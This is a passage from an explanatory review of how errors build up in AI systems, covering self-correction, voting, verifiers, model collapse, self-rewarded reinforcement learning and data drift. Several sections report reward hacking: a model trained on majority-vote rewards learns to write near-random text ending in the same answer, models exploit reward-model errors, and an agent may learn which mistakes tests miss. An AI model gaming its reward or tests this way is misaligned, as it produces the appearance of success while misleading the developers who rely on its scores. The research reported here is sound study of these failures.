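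Tsui attributes the gap to training data. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning data contains no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two of the datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains between 30 and 170. However, in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a range of open-weight models, including models not trained for long reasoning, corrected errors planted in their reasoning.

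But models correct planted errors more easily than natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A planted error usually conflicts with what the model would have calculated, but a natural error is often the model's own result, so checking it produces the same result again.

Reasoning models also recover more often from planted errors than from their own. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of four models. On school maths, the three DeepSeek-R1 models they tested gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their written reasoning still ended in a wrong result. When the reasoning went wrong without a planted error, at most 11% of the final answers were right, judging by the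 paper's counts. Part of this difference may arise because models make their own errors mainly on harder questions.

Much of the checking that reasoning models write out does not change their answers. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight models wrote after reaching their first complete answer to competition and other maths problems. Over 90% of these later checks confirmed the existing answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The extra text took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format.

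Reasoning models may still be able to correct themselves despite these figures. Many first answers needed no correction, and Kang and colleagues didn't count mistakes that a model fixed before its first answer. They also found that training on examples with more checking improved accuracy by about 4 points, nearly all of it through better first answers.

### Why repeated revision can make answers worse

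When a model tries to correct itself, its failed attempt usually stays in its context. Cheng and colleagues call the resulting harm "contextual drag". They tested 11 reasoning models on 8 tasks covering competition maths, science and general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. Each model attempted the problems both from scratch and with one or two wrong solutions in its context, along with an instruction to check them first.

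On the maths problems, most of the open-weight models lost about 10 to 20 points. GPT-OSS-20B fell much further on one set, from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 and two Gemini models lost at most 7.5 points, but Cheng and colleagues tested them only on maths. Some of these sets had as few as ten problems, all chosen because the models that supplied the wrong solutions solved them only some of the time. The losses might be smaller on an ordinary mix of problems.

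The number puzzle, the Game of 24, shows how the harm arises. The player combines four numbers to make 24, so 4, 7, 8 and 8 give (7 − 8/8) × 4. A program can compare the structures of two solutions. After seeing a wrong solution, models produced new ones that were closer to it in structure than those they produced from scratch. They often tried something slightly different that also failed, so they weren't simply copying the answer.

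Most models did worse with an earlier wrong solution than with none, even when they were told it was wrong, which is outside feedback because it rules out an answer. Some could recover after recognising the error themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. Cheng and colleagues trained it to start again after rejecting a solution, which raised its score on the maths set from 18% to 41%, still below the original 52%. The training also made it worse at using correct solutions.

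Repeated revision can turn this into a steady decline. If f and d stay the same in every round, accuracy follows

A(t+1) = (1 − f − d)·A(t) + f

and settles at f/(f + d), whatever it was at the start. Suppose that a model starts at 70%, fixes 15% of its wrong answers in each round and spoils 10% of its right ones. Its accuracy goes to 67.5%, then 65.6%, and eventually to 60%. Contextual drag lowers f, because a wrong answer in view makes another wrong one more likely, and so it lowers the final level as well. A correct-answer signal removes the decline by making d zero.

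Repeatedly revising its answers lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy, while taking the most common answer from separate attempts raised it. Huang and colleagues found a similar advantage for voting in 2023. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers over two rounds produced nine answers in total and scored 83.0% on school maths. A simple vote among nine answers scored 88.2%.

### Voting at each step

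Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to complete a task in which any single error would count as failure. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system worked like this:

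1. The software gave a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy that solves the puzzle.
2. The model returned the next move and the new position.
3. The software asked again in separate calls until one answer had k more votes than any other.
4. The winning answer became the starting position for the next step.

No call saw the earlier attempts, which avoided contextual drag and self-conditioning.

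To find how often a vote goes wrong, suppose that a step has two possible answers and that each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is

p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w

Now reverse every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer ends k ahead, with probability

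p^w · (1 − p)^(w+k)

Dividing this by the previous expression gives ((1 − p)/p)^k, which doesn't depend on w. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one such reversal, so the wrong answer's total chance of winning is ((1 − p)/p)^k times the right answer's. When p is close to 1, the right answer almost always wins, and the error rate per step is therefore about

((1 − p)/p)^k

For p = 0.99, the results are:

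| Lead required (k) | Error rate per step | Chance of a million steps without error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes about four votes per step on average, compared with one for a single attempt, and reduces errors nearly a million-fold. The required lead grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps.

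Voting has to happen at each step, or after few enough steps that a correct answer is likely. At 99% accuracy per step, only about 1 attempt in 23,000 gets all 1,000 steps of a task right, so correct answers would almost never accumulate votes.

For their run, Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, which they estimated would give at least a 95% chance of success. The system made every move correctly. But the prompt supplied the strategy, so the result shows that the model could reliably carry out a plan, not that it could find one. Many tasks also don't divide into small steps with answers that software can compare exactly.

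### Errors that the votes share

The formula assumes independent errors. Suppose instead that a model is 99% accurate on most steps but gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time on 1 step in 1,000. Its average accuracy is still about 98.9%. On the difficult steps, p is 0.1, so wrong votes outnumber right ones nine to one on average, and if the vote requires a lead of four, the wrong answer wins 99.98% of the time. A million-step task contains about 1,000 such steps and is certain to fail. Requiring a larger lead would make the wrong answer more likely to win on those steps.

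Shared errors occurred in the Towers of Hanoi. In a preliminary test of 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both of two runs, but in the full run a few steps were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Very long or wrongly formatted answers often accompanied shared errors, so the software discarded these answers instead of repairing them. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

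Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using different models to make errors less alike. This can help when an odd reaction to one wording causes the error, but not if every version of the prompt omits the same fact and every model learned the same falsehood. All the votes then come from the same information, and the data processing inequality applies to the result of the vote as it does to a single answer.

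### What a verifier adds

A verifier's verdict doesn't depend on how many times the model repeats an answer. A proof checker such as Lean, for example, tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. If a model produces a valid proof with probability p in each independent attempt, the chance of at least one valid proof in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts is correct is 99.5%. A verifier that reliably recognizes correct answers could then select one, whereas majority voting would almost certainly choose a wrong answer if the incorrect attempts all agreed. The verifier can't help a model that never produces a correct answer.

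A proof checker computes its verdict entirely from the proof and the rules, without measuring anything in the world, so a model that never made mistakes could work out the same verdict. The checker supplies reliable computation, and its verdict still counts as outside feedback because it depends on whether the proof is valid rather than on the model's opinion. With such a check, the model can keep every right answer, which makes d zero, as a correct-answer signal does, but nobody has to know the answer in advance.

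The checker can't verify that the formal statement expresses what the user wanted. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list and requires a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The proof is valid, but the user should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The checker also can't verify that a proof's assumptions are true of the world. A bridge may collapse under a load it was proved to hold if the steel is weaker than the engineer assumed.

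Other verifiers can also accept wrong answers. Program tests, for instance, cover only some of the possible inputs. If 1% of a model's attempts are right and the tests wrongly accept 1% of the others, about half of the accepted programs are wrong. More attempts make it more likely that one will pass, but they don't reduce the share of accepted programs that are wrong. An agent that learns which mistakes the tests miss can increase that share.

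## What happens when models are trained on their own output?

When each new model trains on the previous model's output, errors can pass from one model to the next. The same error recurrence applies, but each step is a generation of models.

### Fitting the same curve repeatedly

The simplest case needs no neural network:

1. Draw n samples from a normal distribution with variance σ².
2. Calculate the samples' mean and variance, and use the normal distribution with these values as the model.
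3. Draw n new samples from the model, discard the old ones and return to step 2.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. Their average squared distance from the true mean would be σ² in expectation, but the sample mean differs from the true mean by a squared distance of σ²/n on average, and the estimate excludes this amount. The expected variance is therefore σ²(1 − 1/n) after one generation and σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵏ after k. With n = 100, about 37% of the original variance is left, on average, after 100 generations.

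The mean also drifts at random. After 100 generations it is typically 0.8σ from the true value, so the model is a narrow distribution centered on the wrong value. The median run keeps only about 13% of the original variance, which is less than the average because a few runs with a large variance raise the average.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias from each variance estimate, but the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). This can happen even though the expected variance stays at σ². For example, a number that rises or falls by half with equal probability at each step keeps the same expected value, but one rise and one fall leave it at 75% of its starting value.

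### Why rare cases disappear first

If the mean hasn't moved when the variance has fallen to 37% of its original level, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean are about a third as common as before. Values more than three original standard deviations away are almost 4,000 times rarer.

The same thing happens to words or facts. An item with probability q is missing from n samples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. In 1,000 samples, an item with a frequency of 1 in 100 is almost certain to appear, but one with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent. A model that copies the sample frequencies exactly then assigns the missing item a probability of zero, so the item can never return. Eventually only one item is left. Shumailov and colleagues note that each item's chance of being the survivor equals its original frequency.

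### A language model trained on its own text

Finite samples are one of three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identify. Another is a limited model class. For instance, a single bell curve fitted to the heights of toddlers and adults wrongly predicts many people of in-between height. Without other errors, later models would repeat this mistake but not add to it, because they can copy a bell curve exactly. The third source is imperfect training, which can miss the best available model even with unlimited data.

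They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then split the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation. They measured each model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, on real text. Training on real text had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on artificial text, it rose by 20 to 28 points.

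By the ninth generation of models trained on the output of earlier ones, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models increasingly produced text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some text that the original model would never have produced. Penalizing repetition made perplexity worse.

In another version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the real text, and performance fell only slightly. These models trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the real text may not explain the whole difference. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This favours common text and probably made rare text disappear faster.

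### Replacing the data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that most such experiments throw away the old data in each generation. They instead kept all the earlier data, real and artificial, and added each new artificial dataset to it.

The difference is easiest to see when the model estimates one number, such as an average. The average of each batch of data differs from that of its source by a random error e with variance v. If each batch replaces the last, the errors after n batches add up to e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ, with variance n·v, as for random errors in dead reckoning.

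If the batches accumulate, the average of all the old data is exactly the last model's estimate. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its error changes the estimate by eₙ/n. The total variance is

v·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always less than v·π²/6, or 1.64v

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same result for linear regression. With d inputs, T examples per generation and noise of variance σ², the first model's error is v = σ²d/(T − d − 1). They also consider a case in which the newest model writes the whole dataset, but the dataset grows as fast as the accumulated one. The error then grows roughly as the logarithm of n. In units of v, the errors are:

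| Generations | Replaced | Replaced by larger datasets | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

After 100 generations, only 1% of the accumulated data is real. The error still stays small because the early artificial batches came from models that were close to the truth. But accumulating data doesn't remove the first model's error, because none of the later data contains new information about the world.

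They also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and measured the loss on test stories (lower is better):

| Model | First generation | Fourth, data accumulated | Fourth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
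| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The accumulated data may have improved the models partly because more data meant more training steps. When GPT-2 wrote at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens, replacing the data raised its loss to 5.82. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests what happens to an original dataset, whoever wrote it.)

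Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its test error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and its pictures rarely showed glasses or accessories any more. The regression proof doesn't cover this loss of variety, because it assumes the same inputs and amount of noise in every generation and bounds only the error in the model's average predictions.

### Which case is closer to the web?

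Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that the web accumulates data. Old pages mostly stay online, and training sets have grown from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Shumailov and colleagues stress instead that developers need continued access to text that no model wrote, and that it is unclear how to track AI-written text at scale. Neither paper measures how much of the text on the web is AI-written.

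The two positions are partly compatible, since accumulation works by keeping the original data. But the proof assumes that errors are random and partly cancel. Suppose instead that each model overuses some phrase by an amount b relative to its training data. With accumulated data, the excess after n generations is b·(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), or 1.9b after 10 generations and 4.2b after 100. This is far less than the 99b that replacement gives after 100 generations, but it has no upper limit.

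Fresh real data would provide one. If a share r of each generation's data is new and real, and the latest model writes the rest, the excess x follows

x(next) = (1 − r)·(x + b)

and settles at b(1 − r)/r. This is the error recurrence with a = 1 − r. The limit is 9b if 10% of the data is real and b if half of it is.

Published results conflict on whether mixing real and artificial data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which test error levels off as data accumulate, and another, by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which collapse persists even with real data in the mix. The paper suggests that long-term stability may require fresh real data in every round. Researchers also define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit, so a model that is permanently somewhat worse than one trained on real data hasn't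 collapsed by their definition.

The experiments also follow a single line of models, each learning from its predecessors. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out that models on the web unintentionally train on one another's output. A model may learn new facts from another model's text, but that text can't correct an error both models share.

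### Filtering out artificial data

A developer could try to remove AI-written text before training. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) calculates how well this works with an imperfect detector. If a share α of the data is real, and the detector wrongly rejects a share e₁ of the real data and wrongly accepts a share e₂ of the artificial data, the real share after filtering is

α(1 − e₁) / [α(1 − e₁) + (1 − α)e₂]

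Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 10% of human text and wrongly accepts 20% of AI text. Filtering with it raises the share of human text in a dataset from 50% to 82%, or from 10% to 33%. As models write more like people, the second error rate is likely to rise. If it reaches 90% while the first stays at 10%, the detector accepts both kinds of text equally often, and filtering no longer changes the mixture. A detector that mistakes unusual human writing for AI output would also remove some of the rare text that developers most need to keep.

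Another approach is to keep only the better artificial examples. In tests on medical data, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) found that quality filtering worked better than mixing real and artificial data without filtering, even when only 25% of the data was real. Whether a filter adds information depends on how it measures quality. If it uses the model's own confidence, it may just select the model's most typical output.

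### Using a majority vote as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model also trains on its own output, but a reward decides which outputs become more likely. With correct answers to compare against, the reward supplies outside feedback. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, removed that feedback by having the model vote on what was correct:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each of 16 maths problems.
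2. For each problem, the software treats the most common final answer as correct.
3. Each answer that matches it gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats with new problems.

The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at first improved about as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy on separate test problems peaked at about twice the original. But on DAPO, a set of 17,398 hard problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree.

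The early gains don't require new information, because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, this kind of reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model answers seven problems correctly 60% of the time and three others 30% of the time, and its most common answer to each of those three is wrong. Its average accuracy is 51%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70% and stops there.

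Accuracy can rise further because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the parameter changes from training on majority votes with those from training on correct answers. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 problems. The combined update should still have made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them, because what the model learned from the other problems outweighed the effect of the majority's wrong answer.

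Errors cancel in this way only if they differ from problem to problem. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the correct labels at random, the average update kept its direction. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on answer length, the cosine between the resulting average update and the true direction fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the rule flipped 31% of the labels, the update pointed slightly away from the true direction.

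Rewards based on correct answers still worked better. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with rewards based on correct answers. The runs were too short to show whether a collapse would have followed.

### Why more problems can lead to collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that performance rose and then fell with every self-assigned reward they tested. Runs with 128 or fewer training problems were stable, but those with 512 or more consistently went wrong.

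*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this with a model in which every problem has two possible answers. Each problem has its own parameter, and one shared parameter pushes all the problems towards the same answer. With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets 1/N of the training, while the shared one gets a contribution from every problem. The more problems there are, the longer each one therefore stays undecided. During that time, a chance push towards one answer can change the votes on many problems, and those votes then strengthen the push.

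Write p for the initial probability of each problem's preferred answer, and λ for the strength of the shared parameter's effect. With three votes per problem, Ding's simulations collapse when N exceeds about

2.6 / (λ²·G), where G = ln(0.096 / [p(1 − p)(2p − 1)])

For λ = 0.1 and p = 0.62, the threshold is about 490 problems. It rises to about 10,000 for p = 0.75, and above p = 0.79 the model never collapses. These values of λ and p are only examples, so the thresholds don't apply to any particular language model. Ding also trained a small Transformer with majority votes. Removing the shared direction from its output prevented collapse, and restoring that direction caused a collapse.

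This seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors cancel across problems, but they also found that errors from different training steps have a small part in common. The average cosine similarity between errors from different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for updates from correct answers. Over nine steps, the total error grew slightly faster than random errors would. A small shared error can be harmless in a short run but dominate a long one, as a constant bias does in dead reckoning.

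### Ways to delay or avoid the collapse

Ding's model also fits the results of some remedies that Shafayat and colleagues tested. Training on the easiest third of the DAPO problems delayed the collapse, including when they chose the problems by the size of the majority. On a set of only 30 problems, the language model soon settled on one answer to each. Once all its answers to a problem agreed, they received the same reward, so training could no longer favor one over another.

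Another remedy was to have the original model vote once and keep those answers as fixed labels. Training was then stable and worked about as well as with continually updated votes. The fixed labels contain no outside feedback, but they prevent the model from earning a high reward by giving the same answer to everything. A developer can also stop training when performance peaks. Shafayat and colleagues found the peak by testing the model on 1% of the DAPO problems with known answers, which uses outside feedback only to decide when to stop.

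Rewarding a model for confidence can damage more of its abilities than rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models that collapsed under majority voting still wrote mostly orderly reasoning and did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge. Models rewarded for confidence got worse at those tasks too, because they concentrated their probability on very few tokens. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed in long runs with self-assigned rewards. That model stayed stable on maths when rewarded by majority vote, but collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for confidence.

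Some newer methods reportedly avoid collapse. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 53.0% to 64.4% without using correct answers, and the final version still scored 63.7%. *SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of the model's reasoning and reports maths results at least as good as those from training on correct answers. These results need testing on other models, since Wilson and colleagues point out that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Such gains may come from skills the model already had.

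Using a separate judge doesn't necessarily keep accuracy from falling. *Don't Peek at the Answer* also tried three reward models, which are neural networks trained to score reasoning. With each, accuracy fell to between 0% and 2.2% within about 40 steps. The reward models were separate from the model being trained, but their scores were still predictions of quality, and the model could learn to exploit their errors.

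### Training on checked answers

If most of a model's attempts at a problem share the same wrong answer, a majority-vote reward reinforces that answer, while a reward from a reliable verifier reinforces only correct answers. The model generates every answer in both cases, but the verifier adds outside information by selecting which ones to reinforce.

In STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes out its reasoning and then trains only on the examples that reach the correct answer. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1 as a larger-scale use of the same kind of feedback, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Shafayat and colleagues describe a system by Zhao and colleagues in which the model invents its own programming problems, and running the code shows whether its solutions work. Similarly,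 a proof checker can show whether a formal proof is valid.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on checked artificial data worked much better than training on unchecked data, and sometimes better than training on the full human-written dataset. A model-written dataset can be more useful than a human-written one if it has fewer errors.

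The result also depends on the verifier's bias and on how strictly it selects, as *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows for linear regression. For example, if the true value is 10 but a verifier accepts any value between 9 and 12, repeated training on the accepted values moves the model's estimate towards 10.5. More rounds don't correct this error, because every round uses the same verifier.

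Even with a perfect verifier, the training data can leave out problems that the model rarely solves. If the model makes eight attempts at each problem, it will almost certainly produce a correct answer to a problem it solves 90% of the time, but it has only an 8% chance of doing so for a problem it solves 1% of the time. Training only on accepted answers therefore gives the model mostly examples of what it could already do. Developers can counter this by making more attempts at hard problems and limiting the number of examples from easy ones.

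## What happens when a model stays fixed while the world changes?

A fraud detector that scores card payments takes real payments as input, never its own output, so a mistake on one payment doesn't affect the next, and a is zero in the error recurrence. The detector's error can still grow because the one-step error is f(x) − g(x), the model's answer minus the true one, and g changes while f stays fixed. If g moves away from f by the same amount every month, the error grows linearly. If g swings back and forth with the seasons, the error rises and falls with it.

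### Three kinds of change

Write X for the input, here the details of a payment, and Y for the outcome, fraud or no fraud.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes, but the chance of each outcome for a given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Suppose the detector misjudges 1% of payments in shops and 5% of payments online. If the online share rises from 20% to 60%, the overall error rate rises from 1.8% to 3.4%, although the detector is no worse at either kind of payment.

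Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(Y). Suppose the detector flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 2% of honest ones, and 1% of payments are fraudulent. Out of 10,000 payments, it flags 90 fraudulent ones and 198 honest ones, so 31% of flagged payments are fraudulent. If fraud falls to 0.1% of payments, that share drops to about 4%.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same input can have a different correct answer. For example, criminals may start testing stolen cards with tiny payments. Almost all €2 payments to unfamiliar shops used to be legitimate, but now one in ten is fraudulent, and the detector still lets them all through.

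Real changes usually combine these types, as Holzinger and Colletti note in *Drift Happens* (2026). The definitions also overlap, because label shift usually changes P(Y | X) too. For example, when fraud becomes rarer, a given suspicious payment is less likely to be fraudulent.

### Where the 91% figure comes from

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made the best-known measurement of ageing in deployed models, in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They used 32 datasets from four fields: weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports, and the prices of 11 stocks. They tried four standard types of model on each dataset (penalized linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a neural network), for a total of 128 dataset-model pairs. They chose only data without sudden jumps and only pairs that predicted well at first.

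They then simulated thousands of deployments:

1. Pick a random date and train the model on the year before it.
2. Measure the model's mean squared error on data from around that date.
3. Measure it again on data from a randomly chosen number of days later.
4. Divide the second error by the first.

A ratio of 1 means that the model's squared error has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means that it has doubled. Vela and colleagues report that 91% of the pairs got worse with age.

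They don't state how much worse a pair had to get to count, so the figure doesn't show how large the declines were. It covers only models that predicted a number from tables of data, had one year of training data, and were never retrained, although *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*, a blog post by the vendor Fiddler AI, applies it to AI models in general. The pairs also aren't independent evidence, since 60 of the 128 involve flight delays.

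The models aged in several ways. Some got worse gradually, and a few hardly changed over several years. Others failed suddenly. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while a linear model on the same data remained accurate. In other models the typical error barely rose, but the gap between good and bad cases widened, so someone who checked only the average would have missed the change. Errors could also be seasonal, and these were larger in a neural network trained on three months of Basel weather than in one trained on a full year.

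A fixed model gives the same output for the same input, so its expected error can change only if the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them change. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that drift in the data can trigger ageing but doesn't fully explain it, and that its true causes lie in the models. Choosing data without sudden jumps doesn't rule out slow changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Their comparison does show that one model can be far more sensitive than another to the same change. When a variable's meaning shifts, for example, only the models that rely on it become less accurate.

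### Later evidence on ageing

Holzinger and Colletti studied which kinds of model lose accuracy fastest as their training data gets older. One of their tests used 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, which the models had to label as male or female. They trained each model on all portraits up to some year and tested it on later ones. Convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns, started at about 93% accuracy and averaged 79% on later years. The simplest network fell only from 69% to 62%. The more accurate models lost more, probably because they relied on details of hair and clothing that went out of fashion. They were still better on average, and lost their lead only on the years furthest from their training data.

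The same happened with star ratings predicted from Amazon reviews, but not with the subject categories of scientific papers, where most models lost a similar 3 points. All the text models used a language encoder already trained on a large body of text, which may have made the later papers more familiar.

Medical models can lose nearly all their value. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt commercial models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The worst fell over a decade from an AUC of 0.729 to 0.525. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.)

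Programs can also score lower on new data because their developers have tuned them to one test set for years, which may make them do worse on any other test, old or new. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022) separated this effect from the effect of time in programs that find names in text, whose developers had used the same test set for 20 years. It found evidence that most of the loss came from the passage of time.

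### The training cutoff of a language model

A language model's training cutoff is the date when its training data end. Developers usually state one date, but the model's knowledge may become sparse well before then.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 1,713 questions, selected because nobody could have answered them in advance. A language model drafted the questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025 and later scored the tested models' answers from 0 to 2. An algorithm then looked for dates at which the average score dropped. The last column of the table is the average score divided by the share of questions the model answered, assuming that a refusal scores zero.

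| Model | Date of events | Average score | Refusals | Score per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Until February 2023 | 1.25 | 29% | 1.75 |
| | February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 47% | 1.75 |
| | After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95% | about 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Until September 2023 | 0.72 | 6% | 0.77 |
| | After September 2023 | 0.19 | 32% | 0.28 |

Claude's score first fell almost two years before its stated cutoff of January 2025. That drop came entirely from refusals, since the answers it did give were as good as before. Claude may have learned about fewer of the later events, or its training may have made it more cautious about them. GPT-OSS-120B, whose stated cutoff was July 2024, still answered two-thirds of the questions about events after September 2023, but most of its answers were wrong.

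The measured date also depends on the facts in the test. Pęzik and colleagues put the end of Llama 3.3's knowledge at October 2023, close to its stated cutoff of December 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), which tests models for use in financial research, found that the 70-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell to chance for periods after the second quarter of 2021, though its responses still indicated knowledge of periods up to early 2023. For GPT-5, the measured and stated dates agreed.

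For some subjects, a model's knowledge has no clear cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy on medical guidelines fell roughly linearly with the year of the guideline, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. This is likely in part because people keep writing about a guideline for years, so a recent one appears in fewer training texts than an old one, and the older texts still recommend the guideline it replaced. The same pattern may explain a finding in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) that models asked for the latest instance of a recurring event tend to name one from before their cutoff.

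### How much search restores

A model with fixed parameters can still give current answers if software puts current information into its input. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. GPT-5.6 Luna was right on 23.3% of the open questions it answered without search and 93.5% of those it answered with search.

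Most of the remaining errors resembled one by Luna, which confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. Luna had run one search, opened none of the 18 results, and cited an old article on PayPal's own site. When seven model set-ups received the same search results, 6.4% of answers were out of date if the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% if it cited a page it had opened. Weaker models also opened fewer pages, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that reading helps, but a controlled test does. Gemma-4-31b accepted a player's old club as current in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the right page itself, and in none when the page was already in its prompt. Qwen3-8b, a smaller model, still made this mistake in 8 of 49 cases with the page in its prompt.

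Web search helped less with questions about German law. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) had a language model write cases that depended on amendments made after November 2024, and kept the 115 that legal experts accepted. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction, a form of objection that has been valid only since 1 January 2025. The researchers compared web search with a system that extracts the date of the case and retrieves only the versions of the law in force on that date.

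| Information available | ChatGPT-5.1, right outcome | Right reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7, right outcome | Right reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Web search | 47% | 3% | 63% | 17% |
| Retrieval by date | 83% | 50% | 87% | 51% |

Many of the cases have a yes-or-no answer, which a guess gets right about half the time, so the reasoning columns are the better guide. The date filter also worked for cases decided under an older version of the law. Web search did worse the older the case, probably because it mostly finds the current text. With retrieval, somebody must keep the database up to date instead of the model.

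### Climate emulators in a changing climate

The purpose of a climate emulator is to forecast conditions outside its training data. An emulator that runs stably for centuries can still respond wrongly to a warmer world. *No Epoch Like the Present*, by Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), compared the atmosphere of 1979–1988 with later periods up to 2025 and found that the difference grew steadily. They treat this as covariate shift, because the inputs change while the laws of physics stay the same.

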